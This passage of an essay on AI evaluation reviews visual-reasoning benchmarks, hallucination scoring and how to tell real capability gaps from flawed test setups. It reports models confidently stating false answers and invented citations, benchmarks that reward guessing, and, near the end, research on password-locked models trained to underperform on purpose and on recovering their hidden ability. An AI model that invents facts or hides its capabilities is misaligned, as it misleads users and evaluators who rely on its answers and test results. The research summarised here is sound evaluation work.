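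Neither Levental nor Gazak and colleagues measured what a model could do with tools to crop an image or run code on it. A short program could handle the black squares by dividing the picture into 225 equal blocks and marking each block as filled if most of its pixels are dark. For Sophon, a program could locate the red and blue points and compare their average positions to find which way to move the red set. Levental's results therefore apply to a model without tools, and a model with general tools may not fail in the same way. Writing the program still takes some understanding of the picture. When Gemini tried to use code against instructions, on a grid with printed digits, its program classified every cell as empty, and the model went back to copying the grid directly.

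### Tests with photographs and children's puzzles

*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about real photographs, which are closer than dots and squares to the pictures people usually need help with. The questions cover relative position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and three-dimensional shape. The average photograph shows about 21 objects, about 12 of them partly hidden. A question might require working out that one object is to the left of a second, which is behind a third.

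On questions with four options, people answered 87.6% correctly, compared with 54.9% for the best model, the open-weight InternVL3.5-72B, and 54.3% for GPT-5-mini. On open-ended questions, GPT-5-mini was the best model with 40.9%, compared with 64.9% for people. People missed about a third of the open-ended questions, which suggests that some had several defensible answers or were marked strictly, so the multiple-choice gap of about 33 points is probably a better measure of how far models trail people. GPT-5-mini did best on relative position, at 63%, and worst on size and scale, at 45%. Wasi and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, step-by-step prompts and a system of cooperating agents, and report that some of these helped while others made existing biases worse.

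These models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small versions of larger ones, so their scores are a poor measure of what the best models can do now. The gap is still informative because code helps less here. A few lines of code can average the positions of dots but can't determine which of 21 objects stands behind which.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on puzzles for young children. Its 388 questions are based on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, and cover 22 types of task, such as finding the odd one out or following a tangled line. Two reviewers independently checked that each question had one clear answer that a person could get from the picture. About two-thirds of the questions have no answer options, so guessing adds little to a model's score.

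On a test of visual tasks, adults scored 94.1% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, about 20% behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* lists GPT-5.2 at 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 14.2%. The models ran at their highest reasoning effort, so too little thinking time probably doesn't explain their scores. *KidVis* (2026) also found a substantial gap between 20 models and children aged six and seven on ten simple visual tasks.

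Part of the difficulty in BabyVision may come from having to answer in words. People solve a maze by drawing a path through it, which is easier than describing the path. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the puzzles so that image and video generators could mark the solution on the picture. Another model judged the drawings and agreed with human judges on 96% of them. Although still unreliable overall, the generators showed promising gains at tracking lines and spotting small differences, which fits the idea that models lose some of their ability when they have to answer in words.

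### Where models have caught up

Scores vary far more between tasks than is apparent from the averages. For each task, the table lists human results and the best score among the commercial models tested.

| Task | People | Best commercial model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether two sets of points line up | Level with the best models | Level with or slightly above people | Gazak and colleagues |
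| Following lines through crossings | Near 100% | 83.3% | The Decoder |
| Counting clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Finding the odd one out | 87.5% | 56.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Choosing an answer about a photograph | 87.6% | 54.3% | Wasi and colleagues |
| Connecting lines to their ends | 89.5% | 31.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| Finding two identical figures | 80% | 26.5% | Chen and colleagues |
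| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | At most 20.5% | The Decoder |

The models have nearly caught up on questions that need one overall judgement about a simple picture. They are furthest behind when they have to keep track of many exact details at once, such as every block in a stack or every feature of two similar figures. But the pattern has exceptions, even between tasks that look almost the same to a person. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% at following lines through crossings, where most other models scored zero, but 13.2% at connecting lines to their ends, where GPT-5.2 did better. Each task type has few questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

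Part of AI's apparent weakness in rotation comes from a task that most people also find hard. People's estimates of how far a pattern had turned on the *x*–*y* grid had a correlation of only 0.20 with the true angle, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5.4. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rise and fall exactly with the angle.) On the polar grid, people did better than GPT-5.4, with a correlation of 0.69 to its 0.47.

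The gap is shrinking quickly on at least one of these tests. By June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at 68.5% on BabyVision, up from January's best of 49.7%. That would close about 42% of the gap with adults in five months. However, Moonshot reported the score itself, nobody has verified it, and the listing doesn't describe the test setup, so the model may have used tools. Several of BabyVision's creators also work at Moonshot, so the company at least knew early on what kind of puzzles the test uses.

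None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of autumn 2026. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how well it reasons from images, because ARC Prize's harness sends each board to the model as text, and Levental's grids were also easy as text. The failure on filled squares and the failures of small models on Sophon are not established as robust gaps. The filled-squares failure has an easy remedy that nobody seems to have tested properly, and larger models already do better on Sophon. Counting stacked blocks and reasoning about crowded photographs are better candidates, because models still failed at the first with high reasoning effort and at the second after several remedies. Both still need to be tested on the best current models with tools that can crop, measure and redraw a picture.

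## False statements and failing to say "I don't know"

A model asked for a stranger's birthday may have no information to answer from. The best reply is then "I don't know", but the model often gives a date anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

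Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the example of lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing court cases that a model had invented.

The model fails both by not knowing a fact and by stating a falsehood instead of abstaining (declining to answer). Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, measures only the first failure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to show how much accuracy can leave out.

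| Reply | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, looks slightly better on accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

### Why training produces falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier job of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every text, and one can label a statement true if its probability is above some cutoff. If the sorting goes badly, the model must be giving a lot of probability to false statements, so it will sometimes write them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

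share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of true statements and |*E*| the number of plausible false ones. The term *δ* measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which pretraining tends to make small. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no pattern reveals it, so the share sorted wrongly is about half. The formula then implies that nearly every such birthday the model writes will be false.

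Large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows rules. They have more trouble with facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, a result that goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The reasoning comes from a statistical method that uses the share of items appearing only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed.

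The proof applies to models that imitate their training text closely. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be useless. Developers train models further after pretraining, and could in principle use that training to teach them to abstain when unsure. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a second argument to explain why hallucinations persist.

### What a wrong answer should cost

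Their second argument is that grading rewards guessing. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is right one time in 365, but "I don't know" never earns a point. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, may still rate a reply with invented facts above an honest "I don't know". Developers want high scores on these tests, so they have a reason to build models that guess.

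Kalai and colleagues propose to make wrong answers cost points. They choose a confidence threshold *t*, award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should expect to lose a point by answering, while one that is 95% sure should expect to gain half a point. With *t* at 0.5 the cost is 1 point, and with *t* at 0.75 it is 3. (The preprint gives 2 for the last case, which seems to be a slip, since that penalty belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.)

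Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, already used in some school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, so that a model can decide how cautious to be, and that the best-known benchmarks should adopt this rule instead of leaving it to special hallucination tests. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, calls tests that state the penalty "open rubric" evaluations.

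The proof that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading is simple and sound, but it doesn't show how much of any particular model's guessing comes from its developer's pursuit of benchmark scores. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with a penalty for wrong answers and once without. The SimpleQA comparison is only suggestive, because the two models probably differ in many other ways.

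### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test with a penalty built in. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models get no tools, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number of replies of each kind, the score is

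100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Scores range from −100 for a model that is always wrong to 100 for one that is always right. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt doesn't mention this threshold, and a model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would score lower by following its instructions.

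When the test came out in November 2025, a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models tested. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly, 39% each, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining on 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate.

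Scores have since risen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 the same month, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. In early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 may have passed them.

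The last rise is probably larger than it looks, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Small differences between the spring and autumn figures mean little, because Artificial Analysis (2026) also upgraded its grading models in August.

The published figures can be used to separate the two failures. If *A* is accuracy and *H* the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is *H*(1 − *A*), and the score is 100 × (*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)). By this formula, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, got about 58.5% of the questions right and 4.5% wrong, and abstained or was only partly right on the other 37%. Fable 5.1 got 68% right, the highest of any model, but its score of 46 means that it got 22% wrong, almost five times Carbon's share.

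The table shows what the models' scores would be with a larger or smaller penalty for wrong answers. This assumes that each model would give the same answers whatever the penalty, although a model that knew the penalty might abstain more often.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | None | About 59 | 68 |
| 1 point (the actual rule) | 50% | 54 | 46 |
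| 3 points | 75% | About 45 | About 2 |
| 9 points | 90% | About 18 | About −130 |

Fable wins when answers are graded only as right or wrong, but loses under every scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers. The choice of scoring rule therefore changes which model a developer would want to copy.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) cites Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling information. However, Carbon lost most of the missing points through unanswered questions rather than false statements. The article's headline also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but by Artificial Analysis' measure that was Google's slightly older Gemini 4 Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4%. Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, since a higher accuracy would have put it among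 the top three.

Companies' own figures are harder to use. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complaining that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its tests, including an internal hallucination test.

### Instructions and reasoning effort

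Telling a model that it may abstain is the simplest remedy, but it has been unreliable on its own. DeepSeek-V3 didn't follow the instruction in the birthday question. Every model tested on AA-Omniscience gets a similar instruction, yet when the benchmark launched, all but one attempted at least 65% of the questions, even though the highest accuracy was 39%. Jackson and colleagues don't report results without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat.

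More knowledge hasn't reliably made models more likely to abstain when they lack an answer either. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57%. Combined with its score of 20, this implies a hallucination rate of about 86%, slightly higher than GPT-5's. GPT-5.5 had many more facts available than GPT-5, but it still usually guessed when it lacked the right one.

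More reasoning might help a model notice that it is unsure, but it doesn't always lead the model to decline to answer. *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more often than its ordinary models. o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never declined.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reasoning on longer answers. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. On the first three subjects, a judging program picks five claims from each reply, looks up the cited sources and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. This is stricter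 than counting falsehoods, because a true claim also counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it.

The table shows the share of unsupported claims in answers about legal cases.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | Not reported |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a good deal on this subject, mostly at the first step, but extra effort did not help Opus 4.5. Across all four subjects, turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate only from 58.8% to 53.8%. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer replies when they reason more. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, which gave it more chances to get one wrong.

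### What survives a web search

A search tool largely solves the problem of ignorance on short questions with one clear answer, because the model can look up the fact instead of guessing. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of the test's reference answers are faulty, so there is little room for improvement.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes a test that scores models separately on questions they must answer from memory and questions they may use search to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6% right from memory and 73.2% with search. GPT-5 got 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% and 83.8%. The two sets contain different questions, so these differences are only a rough measure of what search adds, but they suggest that search helps most where a model's memory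 is weakest.

The results on HalluHard are less encouraging. GPT-5.2 had reasoning switched on in both of its columns.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
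| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

On average, about half of Opus 4.5's failures and seven-tenths of GPT-5.2's survived the search tool. Search made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 on legal cases or to Opus on programming. (The programming figures are the share of replies with at least one invented package, function or installation command, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.)

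Search mainly reduced invented sources. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims that failed because of the reference itself fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's had content that the source didn't support. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a claim cites a real paper on SimpleQA but says the test includes time-sensitive questions, when according to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

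Some of this remainder comes from the tools. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have been describing papers from an abstract or a search snippet. A tool that opens the whole document is an obvious next step, but Fan and colleagues did not test one. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

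The judging program makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict on content 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That is good for a difficult task, but it leaves the rates uncertain by several points.

Models seem much less likely to invent things when they have the right document. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani hid documents at different places in a long text and asked models for figures that the documents didn't contain. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, never made one up in 204 questions. GPT-5.5 avoided this 98.1% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. The test is a consultancy's own, and it is simpler than HalluHard because the model only has to notice that something is missing.

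Checking is still necessary despite these results. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that *The New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. A quick search for the name won't expose an invented quotation from a real person, which is the same kind of error as an invented detail from a real paper.

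### Can models tell when they don't know?

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. If that is right, false statements reflect what developers reward rather than a limit on ability. The argument depends on whether a model can tell which of its guesses are likely to be wrong. If it can't, penalizing wrong answers will only make it answer less often, and it will lose right answers along with wrong ones.

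SimpleQA offers a rough check on whether a model can tell which questions it will get wrong. About 24% of o4-mini's answers were right. gpt-5-thinking-mini skipped about half of the questions, and 46% of the answers it gave were right. If it had known about as much as o4-mini and skipped questions at random, that figure would have been about 24%. Across all questions, its share of right answers was about two points lower than o4-mini's and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower, so it must have skipped mostly questions it would have got wrong. The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, but the gap is too large to ignore. Still, more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong, so it was far from perfect at judging which questions to skip.

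Kalai and colleagues cite other evidence for such a signal. In earlier research, a model's internal numbers and its answers to direct questions about its confidence helped predict whether it was right. Software could also compare repeated answers. A model that has learned a birthday should give the same date every time, so the software could ask three times and abstain if the dates differ. This would have caught DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Kalai's birthday, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

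Fan and colleagues asked models about research papers and artworks, some made up and some real but little known. Models were more likely to abstain on the made-up ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training text contains enough about an obscure title to prompt a guess, but nothing about a made-up one. OpenAI similarly points out that a model that knows no Māori can easily say so, but one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer each question.

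This makes partial knowledge the hard case, and learning more facts doesn't remove it, because there will always be some facts that a model has only partly learned. The Princeton study of agents found a similar problem on GAIA, where newer models' confidence was often no better than older models' at separating wrong answers from right ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, its confidence is accurate on average but can't be used to decide when to abstain.

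It is not yet clear whether changing the incentives is enough, but the early signs are good. In version 4.0 of its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test graded right or wrong, and added AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of the nine tests in the current version, so guessing now counts against a model in a ranking that companies care about. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 17% in April to 4% in November, although the questions changed in between. Developers may have responded to the new incentive, or the models may have improved for other reasons. A model that guesses freely can still rank near the top, as Fable 5.1 does.

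In late 2026, models can say "I don't know" on their own. The problem that remains after the change in scoring is smaller and depends heavily on the model. Carbon gave false answers to about 4.5% of AA-Omniscience's difficult questions, and Fable to 22%. Without tools, lack of knowledge is the more persistent problem, since even Fable failed to give a fully correct answer to about a third of the questions.

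When models have tools, the limitation most likely to be robust is their difficulty describing in detail what a source says. But HalluHard's published results come from 2025 models that couldn't open many of the papers they cited. A better test would need a current model that abstains as readily as Carbon, full documents, and a stated penalty for unsupported claims. HalluHard has only the citations, and AA-Omniscience has only the penalty.

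## How to tell a lasting gap from a measurement artifact

HalluHard tested older models in a setup that held them back. These are its main weaknesses, and both are common. Most published evaluations use a model that others had already surpassed, and few papers describe their setup well enough for a reader to judge whether a better setup would have changed the result.

### How often the setup misleads

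Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper and checked a sample by hand. They then compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available to the public at the time of the tests. They measured strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

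In about 82% of the 12,668 papers that could be scored, a stronger model was already available. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median paper's gap grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have been run. Only 18% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read give a test date, so for the rest they assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 scored papers that give a date, the median is 3.52. Those papers may be more careful than most, but their median suggests that the typical gap is well below ten points.

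Papers report settings even less often. Of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21% report whether it was on. Of those on models that can use tools, 6% report whether the model had access to any. Only about 1% of papers report every setting that applies.

Papers with negative conclusions did not test weaker models than papers with positive ones, so the use of outdated models is a general problem and not a tactic of sceptics. It still undermines negative findings more, because a newer model can usually do what an older one could, but an older model's failure is weak evidence that a newer one will fail. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so it is unknown how many published failures would disappear with a current model.

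One estimate illustrates how much a poor setup might hide. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Nine downgrades, including an older model, no tools and a simpler scaffold, would together cut this to an estimated 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and those three also involved changing the model, so the final figure is little more than a guess.

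The evidence on scaffolds is better. Starace gave 139 GAIA questions to five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. The simplest is a loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. In the third, it acts as planner, worker and reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in the simple loop and 84% in the three-role scaffold, the 28-point difference mentioned at the start. GPT-5.5's best and worst scores on those questions were only 6 points apart.

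The 28 points probably overstate the effect of the scaffold's structure. The simple loop came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did about equally well with those two, so the tools may explain much of the difference. The figure also leaves out runs interrupted by a fault in Anthropic's service. Counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The fault occurred when a model fetched a web page, so the discarded runs may have been on harder questions. The fairest figure is probably between 14 and 28 points. All five models also ran with reasoning switched off.

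Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but on the harder ones it was 26, 22 and 28 points. The three-role scaffold helped Anthropic's models on hard questions but made no clear difference to Google's or OpenAI's, so a scaffold that is fair to one company's model may be a poor one for another's.

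### Choosing the model and the tasks

Seven tests can help decide whether a failure reflects something models lack. None is conclusive, but the more of them a failure survives, the less likely it is to be a measurement artifact.

One way to tell is to test the best current model. A claim that AI cannot do something applies to every model, and the strongest one is the most likely to disprove it. But the strongest model overall may not be the strongest at the task. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher because it guessed less. A company may also restrict its best model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's abilities in AI research.

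The tasks must also be valid, which includes being solvable. Some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and a program that searches for one would have shown this before any model was tested. For tasks that a program can't solve, testers can ask people to try. But testers tend to look for faults in the tasks that models fail, so they may never notice a fault that makes a task too easy. A task that people can solve may also be impossible in the model's setup. For example, anyone who could open a PDF could read the papers in HalluHard, but a model without a tool for opening PDFs could not.

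A positive control, a matched task that the model should pass in the same setup, can expose that kind of problem. If the model fails the control too, the setup is a likely cause. Levental's grids of typed characters were the control for the grids of black squares. The models received both as images and gave answers of the same length, so neither the upload nor the answer length could explain why they failed on squares. ARC Prize could have found the fault in its harness by asking a model on move 60 of a game what it had seen on move 5. A control can be too easy to reveal a fault, though. The same question on move 20 would not have revealed the dropped messages, because the harness only began to cut them after about 42 frames.

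### Trying hard enough

People who want the model to succeed, including its developer, should also try the task. Researchers who set out to show a weakness have little reason to keep working once they find it. Developers also know how they trained the model, and that knowledge led OpenAI's staff to suspect that deleting the model's reasoning in ARC Prize's harness was a problem. Even careful testers spread their effort unevenly. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adapting scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and did less for the others.

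Several failed attempts are stronger evidence of a lasting gap when they are independent. Suppose a remedy exists and each team has a 30% chance of finding it. Five independent teams would all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but five teams that copy the same method would all miss it almost 70% of the time. The 1,455 teams in the 2025 ARC contest could build on one another's published code, so they amounted to far fewer than 1,455 independent attempts. Wanting the model to succeed can also mislead people, by tempting them to put the answer into the scaffold or report only the best of many runs.

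If a gap is lasting, gains should level off as effort rises. GPT-6 Astra had not reached its limit in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where its score was still climbing at the highest reasoning effort, and a better harness then took it close to 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 did level off, making unsupported claims about legal cases about 45% of the time at every level of reasoning effort. But the rate fell to 33% when Fan and colleagues gave it web search, so a plateau under one kind of effort is weak evidence that other kinds won't help.

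*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which software repeatedly revised a coding agent's harness. The gains came from changes to the tools, the memory and the code between model and tools, not from changes to the instructions alone. Someone who had tried only better prompts could have wrongly concluded that the model was at its limit. But a harness doesn't always need more software. One of about 100 lines has scores on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as systems a thousand times larger, although the scores are self-reported and come from different models.

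### Watching new models and finding the cause

A lasting gap should persist across model generations. The near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to show one in March 2026 but were gone by September. A failure that persists while other scores rise is stronger evidence, but either result may depend on what developers chose to train on. A failure may disappear because a developer trained on similar tasks, or persist because nobody did.

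The most informative test is whether anyone has found the cause of a failure, because knowing the cause lets us predict what will fix it. If models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because small errors compound, then checking each move should allow much longer solutions, as it did in Meyerson and colleagues' voting system. The cause can also be evidence for or against a lasting gap. In ARC-AGI-3, it was partly a software fault. Models miss birthdays that appear only once in the training text because of how they learn, so more prompting won't supply the missing dates.

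A plausible cause may not be the only one. In Apple's experiment, for example, compounding errors explained only part of the failures. Outsiders can examine the internals only of models they can download, and their findings may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

### Supplying the missing steps

One way to find out why a model fails is to do part of the task for it and see which failures remain. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) did this in *STaD* with problems in arithmetic, dates and harder mathematics. They use "scaffolding" in the teaching sense, to mean solved steps given to the model rather than software around it.

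1. A larger model splits a problem into steps and solves each one.
2. It writes several versions of the problem. One includes the answer to the first step, the next includes the answers to the first two, and so on up to all but the last.
3. The researchers keep the problem only if the larger model solves every version.
4. The model under study tries the original. If it fails, it tries the versions with help, and the smallest number of solved steps that lets it succeed shows where it got stuck.

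In one example, Janet sells the eggs she doesn't use. The model has to add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the total and multiply the rest by the price. It still failed when given the number of eggs she uses, but succeeded when also given the number left over. So it could multiply, but it could not combine the subtraction with the multiplication.

The six small models in the study, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, often failed to combine skills they could use separately. On meeting-scheduling problems, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time when given the steps about overlapping times and 44% when also given the steps about counting the available slots. Models failed some problems even when given every step but the last. On one combination of time arithmetic and unit conversion, this happened on 59% of problems for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and under 2% for a Qwen model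 of the same size. A failure that looks fundamental in one model may therefore not generalize to other models of that size or to AI as a whole.

Extra help also gives a model that failed the original problem several more tries. To check for this, An and colleagues replaced the solved values with uninformative text, and accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%. That suggests rewording and luck explain only a small part of the gain. A more basic limit is that a model given four of five answers has done only a fifth of the work, so the method shows where a model gets stuck but not whether it can do the whole task.

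### Fixing mechanical errors

A related approach is to remove the trivial mistakes and look at what is left. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a set of agent tasks carried out through nine simulated apps. They reviewed the failures with help from GPT-4o, which assigned each one a main cause. Qwen3-8B often called an app without reading its instructions, got an error, guessed again, and eventually lost the login details it had already obtained.

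McClendon and colleagues then ran copies of the same model in three roles. One summarized the history and kept the login details, one chose the next action, and one corrected the proposed code using the app's instructions but without seeing the earlier conversation. With a compressed version of the model, successes rose from 5 to 10 of 168 tasks. Errors in calling the apps fell from 29 to 15, while planning errors rose from 43 to 54, or from 26% to 34% of failures. The researchers think the planning errors were already there but hidden by the errors in calling the apps.

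That is plausible, because a task that fails at the login never reaches the point where a bad plan would matter. But both the gain and the shift in causes are small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-4o had to choose one main cause for each failure, though failures often had several. The scaffold also introduced errors on the hardest tasks, where the correcting copy sometimes invented login details because it couldn't see the real ones.

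Another result for the same model makes it hard to call the remaining errors fundamental. McClendon and colleagues cite a project called ReMe, in which Qwen3-8B without added memory averaged 15% over four attempts at AppWorld, compared with 5.4% for their own uncompressed model. They attribute the difference to ReMe's use of several attempts, but more attempts don't raise the average, only the chance of at least one success. Something else in the setup must have nearly tripled the score, and the planning errors might also have been different in that setup.

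### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Fine-tuning can show whether a model has an ability that prompts don't bring out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, measured how well this works by deliberately hiding abilities. Like Harding and Sharadin, they count a model as having a capability if some prompt brings it out, but they add that the prompt must not supply the ability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to act as a professional translator, but may not give it a dictionary.

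Researchers trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Without the password, a programming model with 7 billion parameters wrote code about as badly as one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

On programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. One solved exercise can't teach a model to program, so a large jump in performance after one example shows that the ability was already there. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also recovered ability on other kinds, even those locked with a different password.

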